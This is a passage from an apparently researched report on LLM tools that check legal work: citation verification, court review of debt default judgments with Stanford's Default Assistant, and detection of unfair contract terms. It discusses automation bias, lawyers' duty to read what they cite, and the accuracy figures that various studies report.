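A second model may also defer to the first tool's findings. *Trusting the Tool* tested this by asking LLMs to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and giving them notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, and others wrongly listed an existing check as missing. The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

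False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it first tested each note against the code in a separate step and then saw which notes had failed. Another model gained half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

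If one AI tool reports that 58 of 60 citations are sound, a second model that reads the report will probably check the two flagged citations closely and accept the other 58, much as people do with an automated aid. It would be safer to withhold the first tool's verdicts and have the second model compare each citation with the cited opinion.

The size of the effect may differ in law. The models were given all the code they needed, whereas a legal checker must first find the right opinion. This could make deference worse, because accepting the assurance saves more work.

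A small pilot in the same study also suggests that checklists can make a model less accurate. One model judged 10 of 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions correctly when it worked through the code step by step. When the researchers gave it the analyser's facts as a checklist, it got five or six pairs right, because it declared more functions safe after completing the list. Citation checkers also work through lists, so this effect is worth testing on briefs.

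In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two LLMs acting as peer reviewers found 12.1% of the errors. When told to cross-check the claims, they found 22.2%. The models gave papers average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, including papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

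The two models' weaknesses only partly overlapped. On the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numerical contradictions and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%, so adding Pixtral would have helped someone using only Qwen. But neither model found any of the reversed trends under the ordinary instructions, so running both would not have helped there. Alharbi also gave an LLM the paper and both reviews and had it act as editor. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a simple rule based on the average score.

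These detection rates are weak evidence of how well a current citation checker would perform, because both models are older ones with openly available weights. Alharbi also did not measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have found. But the papers contained the evidence needed to expose most of the errors, so having the right text in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will compare one passage with another.

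The closest test to legal work comes from Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs on the exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. The official committee passed none of the models. GPT-4o also marked written answers using the committee's criteria, and its marks often differed from the committee's.

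GPT-4o had to award up to 30 of 100 points for the use of existing, necessary and applicable law. It received the criteria and the answer but apparently no legal texts, so it had to rely on its training to recognise an invented provision. This is much like asking one chatbot whether another's citations are real. However, written answers to a single exam case are too few to measure how often a model makes mistakes when grading this way, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

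The same researchers got much better results on narrow formal questions, such as when someone filed an appeal and what fee they paid. On 101 prepared cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. Most of the answers were in the documents, and ordinary code calculated the deadlines. Looking up a case name or a page number is a similarly narrow task, while judging whether an opinion supports an argument is closer to the written exam.

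### The duty to read

In US federal courts, a lawyer's duty to check filings comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who files a paper certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim*, the Second Circuit appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on to confirm that they exist and are valid. Having software check a citation does not meet that requirement.

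Failla explained that a court in her circuit must find subjective bad faith before it imposes sanctions on its own initiative. She found bad faith because Feldman either knew that his use of AI would produce false citations or was aware of a high probability that it would. A lawyer who sincerely trusted a citation checker for the first time could therefore breach the duty and still avoid such a sanction.

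Rodriguez (2026), in *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era*, proposes removing the bad-faith requirement from these proceedings, clarifying what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves, and ending the "safe harbor" for hallucinations. The safe harbor gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing before an opponent asks for sanctions. Ending it might deter careless filing, but it would also remove an incentive to correct mistakes quickly. It is already becoming harder for lawyers to plead a sincere mistake. Edwards wrote in the Louisiana order that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse".

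Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations. The judges wrote that no court paper should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", wording that closely follows *Noland*. Mondaq's *California appellate courts remind practioners to avoid citing AI hallucinations* describes a later California panel that agreed with *Noland* and held that lawyers cannot delegate this check to any form of technology.

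In 2024, the American Bar Association took a similar position in Formal Opinion 512, its first formal ethics opinion on lawyers' use of AI. The opinion calls for human oversight and fact-checking, according to Straight Arrow News. It is advisory, while a court can enforce its own standard with fines.

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It concerned two cases in which lawyers used, or were suspected of using, AI and put false material before the courts. In one, a barrister seeking temporary housing for a homeless man cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*, with a reference number that belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide accommodation during a review, when it only allows them to. A tool that checks whether cases exist would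 have caught the fake citation but not the misstatement of the Act.

The court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in court or in advice to a client. Its examples are official databases of legislation and judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A second chatbot would not qualify. A search tool connected to one of these databases could lead the lawyer to the right judgment, but the lawyer would still have to check the judgment itself, because the tool's summary is not authoritative.

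The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work. US courts apply the same principle. In a Kansas case that Straight Arrow News describes, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000. One had used ChatGPT, and the other three had signed the documents without checking them.

*Ayinde* goes further than the American decisions by addressing managers. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to ensure that everyone they lead understands and meets these duties, and the court said it would ask about those measures in future cases. It noted that plenty of guidance on AI already existed. Public criticism alone will rarely be a sufficient sanction, and a lawyer who files false citations should usually expect a referral to the regulator.

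Some firms have introduced such measures only after getting into trouble. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a US firm that paid $55,721.20 in opponents' fees and then adopted a citation-checking policy. Its lawyers must now check every pleading in full, including whether the cited cases are still good law.

### The cost of reading everything

A lawyer who must read every authority loses much of the time that AI saves. If it takes ten minutes to find a case and read the relevant part, Feldman would have needed ten hours for his 60 cases. That is a serious burden for a lawyer who works alone and bills a client of modest means, and Feldman said he was short of time.

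Detecting an invented case takes far less time than reading a real one. In a New York case, Tricia Lindsay filed briefs citing many non-existent cases and claimed that she had manually compared citations with legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that a manual check would have "instantly shown" that each citation was fake or inaccurate. He fined her $2,500. At one minute each, Feldman could have looked up all 60 citations in an hour, while MacMull's side later charged for about 73 hours.

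Reading the real cases takes time, but lawyers had to do it before AI. A lawyer who finds cases by research reads at least part of them when choosing which to cite. An AI draft comes with cases that no person chose, so the lawyer has to read them at the end, and this feels like extra work. AI therefore saves less time on a brief with many citations than its drafting speed suggests. A lawyer can reduce the reading by citing fewer cases, and Failla told Feldman that he should not have cited anything he could not verify.

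Lawyers can still work more efficiently by using audit tools to decide what to check first. A lawyer could start with citations that a database cannot find, then check quotations that do not match the opinion, and then read the cases the argument most depends on. Finding a serious error early leaves time to change the argument. But the lawyer must still read the citations at the bottom of the list, which will get the least attention if time runs out. People also tend to search less carefully where a tool has found nothing.

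The objection is strongest for people who cannot access the sources. Feldman complained that not everyone has access to the "walled garden[s]" of Westlaw and Lexis. Failla agreed this was technically true but called it a red herring in his case, since the decision he needed was in other filings and he could use a library. A person without a lawyer may have neither option, and the gaps in free US databases then make the duty hard to meet. In *Ayinde*, the court could at least point to the National Archives' free database of judgments.

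## Court review of debt cases with an AI assistant

Most default judgments happen because the defendant never answers the lawsuit, not as a punishment like the one in *Flycatcher*. The court decides for the plaintiff without hearing the other side. In Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When nobody objects that a claim is too old or a document is missing, court staff have to notice the problem. If they don't, the debtor may lose part of their wages to a company that never proved its case.

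The plaintiff is often a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid accounts from lenders and collects the money itself. California requires a debt buyer to state certain facts in its complaint and support them with sworn evidence. The facts include the balance when the lender wrote the debt off (the charge-off balance), the date of the last payment, the debtor's last known address and every later owner of the debt. The company must also sue within four years of the last payment.

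Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per request, and the files in a sample used by Stanford researchers averaged 55 pages. The researchers worked with the court on an LLM tool for reviewing these requests, the Default Assistant, and tested it with law students. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues reported the first results in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* in May 2026. They revised the paper in June after dropping about a dozen cases, and most of the figures changed slightly.

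### Judgments the court should not have granted

The researchers first audited judgments that the court had already granted. In the May version, 37 of 100 needed an amendment before judgment, four should have been for a smaller sum, and the court should have refused four altogether. In the June revision, which covers 188 judgments, the shares are 32%, 10% and 4%.

The 4% had a fatal defect: the claim was too old, no valid sworn declaration supported it, or the company had not proved who owned the debt. In the 10%, the amounts in the complaint and the request for judgment did not match. The 32% contained technical errors that the plaintiff could probably have fixed, such as an address with no supporting evidence. So a faulty judgment does not necessarily mean the person owed nothing.

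The revision estimates that Los Angeles may have over a thousand erroneous judgments a year, and 4% of the 30,000 requests would be 1,200. But the 4% rate is based on only about eight of 188 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The audit also covered only debt buyers, while the 30,000 requests include those from other creditors.

In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had fatal defects, and the court granted all six.

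Reviewing 30,000 cases a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or about one full-time lawyer. The law students who labelled the cases for the audit took 14.1 minutes per case, and at that pace the court would need three or four full-time reviewers. The researchers agree that hiring would help, but point out that filings are rising and that debt buyers may use AI to file even more. Still, the largest trial court in the country seems able to afford a few extra salaries, so the tool should be compared with hiring more reviewers as well as with the present four-minute review.

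### How the Default Assistant works

The tool covers seven legal requirements and splits them into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives a date of last payment. A case fails a requirement if it fails any part of it. For each question, the tool goes through the same steps:

1. Text-recognition software converts the PDFs, some of which are scanned images, into text. The tool stores each page separately.
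2. A search retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match the question.
3. An LLM, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotations and tables it needs to answer.
4. Ordinary code looks for each extract in the file. It discards any it cannot find and replaces the others with the exact text from the file.
5. The LLM receives the confirmed extracts, recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and writes a short explanation that cites them.

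In one example, the reviewer must decide whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. The screen shows the recommendation "Satisfied" and a sentence from page 2 of the complaint that dates the payment to 4 December 2022. The reviewer can open that page, with the sentence highlighted, before choosing an answer.

The model has to find its evidence before it answers, so it can't support a recommendation with an invented quotation, the failure that ruined Feldman's brief. But the code confirms only that the words are in the file. The model can still pick the wrong date, or pick the right one but miss a page that contradicts it. The code presumably searches the converted text of scanned pages, so a misread digit could also pass the check. If the search in step 2 misses the relevant page, the tool may wrongly report that evidence is missing. Worledge and colleagues report that such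 misses were rare in the 20 cases they used for development.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session and paid each with a $100 gift card and dinner. The students began with 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with a court attorney who specialises in default judgments. The training included practice cases, and the students kept printed reference materials.

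The researchers then assigned the students at random to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups used a website with the case files and the same checklist of requirements, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations and quotations. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to 10 minutes for each. If time ran out, the website recorded any unanswered item as satisfied.

That last rule could exaggerate the tool's benefit, because slower reviewers would leave more items unanswered and so miss more defects. The effect is probably small, since the published times imply that students took about 5 minutes 45 seconds per case without the tool and 4 minutes 15 seconds with it, both well under the limit.

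With 12 cases each, 66 students would have completed almost 800 reviews, but the researchers analysed 204 per group in the revision. They do not explain the difference, though they may have kept only cases that both groups reviewed.

The researchers scored the students against the majority label from three law students who had read each case independently. For the five requirements with any defects, the labellers' agreement beyond chance was between 0.50 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the "errors" in the experiment may therefore be reasonable disagreements about close cases.

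### Fewer errors, but mostly of one kind

According to the June revision, the tool raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. The figure in the May version was 4.9 points, or 5.6%. In both versions, the time per requirement fell by 25.9%.

Students in each group made 1,428 decisions across 204 reviews of seven requirements. The published scores imply that those without the tool got 167 wrong and those with it got 91 wrong, a reduction of nearly half. The 6% gain therefore understates the improvement. The table shows where errors fell, using counts calculated from the precision, recall and error rates in the revision.

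| Requirement | Defects | Found without tool | Found with tool | Wrong rejections without tool | Wrong rejections with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
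| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| All | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Of the 76 errors that disappeared, 68 were wrong rejections, in which a student had rejected a sound item. Wrong rejections delay debt buyers, whereas missed defects can cost debtors money, so most of the improvement in this experiment would have benefited the plaintiffs. The court rejects almost nothing at present, so it has few wrong rejections to prevent. The tool would have to help there mainly by finding more defects, and in the experiment recall (the share of defects found) rose only from 75% to 84%.

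Six of the eight extra defects violated one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than it claimed in the complaint. Recall of these mismatches rose from 0.61 to 0.94 (from 0.58 to 0.95 in the May version). Accuracy on this requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, because students with the tool also rejected five more sound cases. The higher recall is probably the most useful result for debtors, since a mismatch can directly increase the sum they have to pay, but it isn't visible from accuracy alone.

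Recall on the debtor's address fell by one defect. Recall on the charge-off balance also fell in the May version, from 14 to 13 of 17 defects, but it rose from 11 to 12 of 14 after the researchers dropped the dozen or so cases. Because the direction changed so easily, this result isn't evidence of either a rise or a fall. There is much stronger evidence that total errors fell, both for these two requirements and for the last payment date, where the drop was statistically significant.

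The students' training, checklist and extra time seem to have mattered more than the AI in finding fatal defects. Students without the tool found eight of the 11 cases with a fatal defect, and students with it found nine. The court had caught none of the six such cases in its random sample. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit checklist, which the court does not use as standard, may have improved accuracy by itself; the court could introduce one without buying software.

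A checklist alone would also lead to sound cases being rejected, though. In catching those eight cases, the unaided students rejected about 35 sound ones on the same grounds, and the tool cut this to about 18. Experienced staff would presumably make fewer such mistakes than students. But if a court wants to become much stricter with so little time per case, a tool that halves the wrong rejections would make the change more practical.

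### Students, tool and both together

The revision also scores the tool's recommendations without human review. They were wrong in 106 of the 1,428 decisions (about 93% accuracy), compared with 167 for students alone (about 88%) and 91 for students using the tool (about 94%).

The students and the tool together did better than either alone on six of the seven requirements. This is better than many human-AI teams do, but the lead over the tool alone was only 15 decisions, and the researchers did not find it statistically significant. On the seventh requirement, mismatches between request and complaint, the tool alone was right 93% of the time, and the students made its results slightly worse.

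Unlike the May version, the June revision reports how often students followed the tool's wrong recommendations, which is a concern because of automation bias. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. These cases were few for any one requirement but occurred across the requirements, and the researchers conclude that over-reliance is hard to eliminate.

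The students also relied on the tool too little. If they caught more than half of its 106 mistakes, they followed at most 52, so at least 39 of their own 91 errors came from overruling a correct recommendation. Teaching reviewers to be more suspicious of the tool could therefore easily have made their decisions worse.

These students seem to have been more independent than the developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues, who largely stuck to the issues GPT-4 had raised. One reason may be the form the students had to fill in. The Default Assistant gives a recommendation on every requirement, and the reviewer has to answer each one, including those where the tool found nothing wrong.

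### The test with changed names

The researchers tested whether the AI tool treated defendants differently because of their race or gender. In 155 cases, they replaced the defendant's name throughout the files with common names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women, running each case once with a name from each of the eight groups.

The largest difference in average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points, between female and male names. The differences between racial groups were smaller. A statistical test supported the conclusion that every true difference was below two points. These results are reassuring and make sense for questions such as whether a date appears in a sworn statement. But a gap of 0.76 points would mean about one extra wrong recommendation in every 19 cases.

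The fairness test is narrow. It changed only the name in each file, so it cannot detect bias linked to addresses or spending patterns, which the researchers leave for future work. It also compares overall accuracy, which can be the same for two groups even if one has more missed defects and the other more wrong rejections. Only the tool reviewed the altered files, so the test would not reveal whether human reviewers accept "Satisfied" more readily for some defendants than for others.

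### Why checkable quotations might help

The designers of the Default Assistant relied partly on *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a way through. If an AI just answers yes, the person can either trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

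Many AI explanations don't show whether the AI's answer is right. An AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the cheerful phrases that influenced it, and these look convincing even if the reviewer hated the film. Fok and Weld contrast this with a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, which one sentence from a trusted source settles.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five tasks where the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five tasks, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing the studies' results.

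In their maze example, a drawn route that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Court files have a similar limit, because a quotation can show that a sworn statement contains the debtor's address but not that the address is missing from all 55 pages. A reviewer can therefore check "Satisfied" quickly but has to search the file to check "Not Satisfied". This helps debtors, because a wrong "Satisfied" is the mistake that allows a bad judgment. It doesn't fully protect them, since another page may contradict the quoted one.

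Later experiments partly support the idea. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI, some of them wrong. When a wrong answer came alone, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time. Links to sources lowered this to 68.2%, but a written explanation raised it to 82.8%. With both, it was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link.

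The Default Assistant also combines an explanation with sources, the combination that hardly helped in that experiment. However, it shows the quoted words on the screen, so a reviewer can compare them with the recommendation without clicking.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a design closer to this one in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from science articles, and about 30% of its answers were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an LLM's explanation. Those with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and were comparably accurate. Those with the explanations also worked faster but detected fewer errors. For complex answers, the whole document may still be the safer choice.

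Irons and colleagues told the LLM to justify each answer, right or wrong, which may have made its explanations unusually misleading. But an LLM that has just recommended "Satisfied" will normally produce an explanation that supports that recommendation, even without such an instruction. The court could try showing reviewers only the quotations. In the example about the last payment, the explanation only repeats the date in the quoted sentence, so a reviewer would lose nothing without it.

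Law students have shown a similar preference for original text over an AI's account of it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone did not help.

The Stanford experiment does not show whether the tool's quotations reduced over-reliance, because no group received the recommendations without them. The students may have improved because they checked the quotations, or simply because the tool was more accurate than they were. Adding a third group that received only the recommendations could have separated these explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure that would also help, a score of how well an AI's justifications let people tell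 its right answers from its wrong ones.

### From four hours to months of use

Unlike the students, court staff often have months of experience with hundreds of cases and get feedback from judges, so they might notice the tool's mistakes more easily or benefit less from its help. They also have only about four minutes per case, roughly what the students took with the tool, so the 25.9% time saving may never occur in court. Staff might use the same four minutes to review more carefully or, under pressure to clear a backlog, accept the tool's recommendations in one minute.

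Reviewers may also check less carefully once the tool has been right for weeks. In the experiment, the tool made about one mistake in every two cases, so a student would have seen around six in an evening, which could have kept them alert. If the researchers replace GPT-4.1 with a newer model, mistakes should become rarer, but staff may stop looking for them.

In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge who supports tools of this kind, warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. For example, the tool might misread a form that one large debt buyer attaches to every case. The court could correct such a mistake everywhere at once, but only after someone had noticed it.

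The law may also change faster than the software. Several judges at the court are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which would change what counts as adequate evidence from a debt buyer. The researchers built the tool so that they can add or remove each requirement separately, but they concede that any such system makes a court's practices harder to change.

The same court is testing another AI tool, Learned Hand, which summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings for about half a dozen civil judges. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), District Attorney Nathan Hochman objects that a draft greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. The Default Assistant handles narrower questions, but it also shows its answer before the reviewer has given one. The court could hide the Default Assistant's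 recommendations in a random share of cases until the reviewer has answered. This would show how much the tool influences staff and keep them in practice.

The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, but no results appear to have been published. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (August 2026) describes the Default Assistant as one of several tools that the team is piloting and evaluating under a grant of up to three years. Much of that project concerns evictions, where staff would have to check leases and rent records instead of credit card statements, so the experiment with debt cases is only indirect evidence for eviction cases.

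The field study will need to audit granted judgments, because a defect that both the tool and the reviewer miss will otherwise go unnoticed if the defendant never appears. The study will also have to be large. If 4% of judgments have fatal defects without the tool, detecting a fall to 2% would take more than 1,000 judgments with the tool and as many without it. Having three readers spend 14 minutes each on every case would take about 1,600 hours.

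## Finding unfair terms in consumer contracts

The Default Assistant checks debt files for things that California law lists, such as the date of the last payment. Consumer contracts are harder to check because there is no complete list of unfair terms. Consumers also give these contracts little attention. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that an internet user would need over 200 hours a year to read privacy policies. Reading the terms would not help much, since the user can only accept them or go without the service.

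### What makes a term unfair

In the EU, Directive 93/13 covers terms that the consumer did not negotiate individually. Under Article 3, such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An annex gives examples of terms that may be unfair, and the EU's Court of Justice has added detail in a few dozen judgments.

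If a court finds a term unfair, the term does not bind the consumer. Most consumers never sue, so every member state also lets a consumer organisation or public authority challenge a company's terms without waiting for a dispute.

A tool can rarely establish that a term is unfair. According to Lippi and colleagues, a term's unfairness is certain only once a competent body, such as a court, has ruled on that kind of term. Courts have ruled, for example, on terms that send consumers to a court in another country. With other terms, a lawyer has to argue that the imbalance they create is unacceptable, and may lose.

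Whether a term is unfair can also depend on the circumstances and the rest of the contract. A term that lets either side end the contract may be fair for one service but unfair for another, where the customer would lose an email address or apps they had paid for. One paragraph of Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, which looks clearly unfair to a European consumer on its own, but the next paragraph exempted people whose national law lets them sue at home.

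### How CLAUDETTE classified sentences

CLAUDETTE is a detector of unfair terms that predates LLM tools. To train it, legal experts marked up the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Amazon, Netflix and WhatsApp. They looked for eight kinds of clause and labelled each clause they found clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. The table shows their main rules and the number of clauses they labelled potentially or clearly unfair.

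| Category | How the experts labelled it | Clauses | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Potentially unfair if broad; clearly unfair if it covers injury, intentional harm or gross negligence | 296 | 49 |
| Unilateral termination | Potentially unfair if it gives reasons; clearly unfair if it allows termination for any reason or without notice | 236 | 48 |
| Unilateral change | Always potentially unfair | 188 | 49 |
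| Content removal | Potentially unfair if it sets conditions; clearly unfair if the provider has full discretion | 118 | 45 |
| Contract by using | Always potentially unfair | 117 | 48 |
| Choice of law | Fair if it is the law of the consumer's country; otherwise potentially unfair | 70 | 47 |
| Jurisdiction | Fair if consumers can sue where they live; clearly unfair if they have to sue elsewhere | 68 | 40 |
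| Arbitration | Potentially unfair; clearly unfair if it takes place abroad or the arbitrator need not apply the law | 44 | 28 |

The software learned which words and short phrases distinguish these clauses from the rest of a contract. "Sole discretion", "any time" and "we may" were among the most telling. The best version combined five classifiers by majority vote and had a precision of 82.8% and a recall of 79.8%. The average contract in the set had 188 sentences, about 21 of them faulty. At those rates, the tool would raise about 20 flags per contract, three or four of them wrong, and miss about four faulty sentences. The public website used a faster version with slightly lower scores.

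These scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, not with court rulings. The experts always labelled a right to change the terms as potentially unfair, because the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on such clauses. Flagging such a clause therefore counts as correct even if a judge would uphold the clause. The share of flagged clauses that a court would find unfair is probably well below 82.8%.

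Most of the classifiers also judged each sentence separately, so they could not connect the two Dropbox paragraphs. Two considered sentence order but scored no better overall. Lippi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to work on context next.

### What LLMs have changed

CLAUDETTE highlighted sentences and assigned them categories. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020) also linked clauses to the legal reasons why they may be unfair, so that a system could explain its flags. *LegalBench* (2023) included CLAUDETTE's eight categories in a set of legal reasoning tests for LLMs.

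With an LLM, developers no longer need thousands of labelled sentences. They can describe the fault in ordinary words and supply the relevant law, and the model can read the whole contract and suggest better wording. But an LLM that restates a clause can drop or add an exception, an error CLAUDETTE could not make because it only highlighted the original text.

The legal test for unfairness remains open-ended. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022), a law article from the CLAUDETTE project, argues that software can automate the assessment only "to a certain extent".

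### The Polish authority's tool

Poland's Office of Competition and Consumer Protection (UOKiK) uses a tool called ARBUZ to search for unlawful clauses. The National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) won UOKiK's 2021 competition for the software. OPI PIB's *Artificial Intelligence detects illegal clauses in agreements* puts the project's cost at 1.45 million złoty. UOKiK has used the tool since the beginning of 2023, according to Chambers' *Consumer law AI is reviewing your contract templates online right now*, an article for businesses.

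ARBUZ scans standard contracts that companies publish online or that consumers send in. It learned what to flag partly from Poland's register of abusive clauses. It also helps produce official documents for a case.

A flag has no legal effect by itself. UOKiK's staff decide whether to intervene. According to UOKiK's *Abusive clauses*, the office's President rules on whether a clause is abusive. Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran (2025), two of the office's lawyers, write in *Deploying AI-based tools* that someone with relevant professional knowledge should verify the results. They also report that ARBUZ needs continuous training and human supervision, which take considerable time and effort.

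OPI PIB says the tool saves time and lets staff examine contracts before anyone complains. But neither its announcement nor the lawyers' presentation reports precision, recall or the number of cases that began with a flag. The share of flags that staff dismiss would be especially useful. A share near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking, particularly if the software has already prepared the paperwork.

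The register has given the tool a firmer standard than the Directive's general test. Chambers describes a Court of Justice ruling that a term is invalid if it is equivalent to a registered clause. A tool that compares wording is well suited to checking for such equivalence. However, in its reply to a petition to prolong the register, UOKiK (2026) referred to a repeal due on 17 April 2026. Old entries can still serve as examples, but staff will need to keep adding newer decisions.

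### ContractNerd and litigated leases

Tenants usually have to judge a lease without a team of lawyers. Sinkala, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *ContractNerd*, describe a tool from New York University that uses Meta's Llama 3.3 model to review leases and employment contracts. The user uploads the contract and selects a jurisdiction, and the tool sorts what it finds into four categories:

- Missing clauses, such as a procedure for returning the deposit. The tool looks for these by comparing the lease with a standard one.
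- Unenforceable clauses, such as a ban on withholding rent for any reason. The tool compares each clause with stored regulations.
- Legal but risky clauses, such as a ban on pets that makes no exception for service animals.
- Legally sound clauses.

Sinkala and colleagues compared ContractNerd with three commercial tools on 102 rental clauses, 32 of them unenforceable. The clauses came from disputes that had reached court, so the researchers could check the tools' answers against the rulings.

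ContractNerd had a precision of 78.1% and a recall of 75.8%. These figures imply that it correctly flagged about 25 unenforceable clauses, missed seven or eight, and wrongly flagged a similar number of sound clauses. The sample is small, so the true recall could plausibly be from 60% to 90%. The closest competitor, goHeather, had a precision of 67.2% and a recall of 70.5%, and the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant. goHeather's published accuracy of 74.6% is also inconsistent with its precision and recall, which imply an accuracy of about 80%.

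Clauses from court cases are an unusual sample. Nearly a third were unenforceable, probably more than in an ordinary lease, so precision would be lower in everyday use. But clauses that people litigate may be harder to judge than most. The model may also have seen some of the published rulings during training. The test measures only how well the tool finds unenforceable clauses, not how well it notices missing clauses, which has proved difficult for LLM checkers elsewhere.

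In a separate comparison on 26 lease clauses, six reviewers preferred ContractNerd's analyses to goHeather's. Five of the six were not contract experts, so their preference is better evidence that the explanations seemed useful than that they were correct. Clayton Gillette, a professor of contract law, also compared the two and generally found ContractNerd more complete. But he doubted its claim that the law prohibits a tenant from waiving a particular kind of court action. He noted that tenants cannot be forced into such a waiver, but that it may be enforceable if they agree to it.

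Whether a clause should be flagged can depend on a number elsewhere in the lease. For example, New York caps late fees at $50 or 5% of the monthly rent, whichever is less, so a fixed $50 fee is lawful if the rent is $1,500 but not if it is $800. ContractNerd explained the cap but called the clause enforceable in most contexts. A tenant paying $800 would have to do the calculation to discover that the fee was too high.

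Sinkala and colleagues intend the output only as advice, but they warn that its quality may persuade users that it is authoritative. A disclaimer can state that the output is only advice, but it doesn't help the tenant tell which flags are wrong.

### Planting faults in contracts

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested LLMs on a much larger set of faults. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant 23,955 discrepancies in US commercial contracts, producing over 7,500 altered versions. About half of the discrepancies contradict another part of the contract, such as when one section requires a company to keep data for five years and another requires it to delete the data within two. The rest are meant to conflict with the law. For example, a clause that required an employer to provide meal breaks might be changed so that the employer only has to encourage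 them.

In the simplest test, a model had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On contracts from CUAD, a collection of commercial agreements marked up by experts, GPT-4o-mini missed roughly half of the altered versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90%, but its precision was just under 50%. Its published scores imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so despite its high recall, it showed almost no ability to tell the two apart.

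Some of those apparent false positives may have been correct, since real commercial contracts contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues similarly found real citation errors in briefs they had assumed were sound. A yes-or-no answer about an entire contract is also not very useful, because the reader needs to know which clause to look at.

When the models had to locate and explain the faults, adding an example to the prompt led to fewer missed faults but more false flags. Explanations scored around 4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. Even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. A consumer would probably find such an explanation convincing because it is clear and its omissions are hard to notice.

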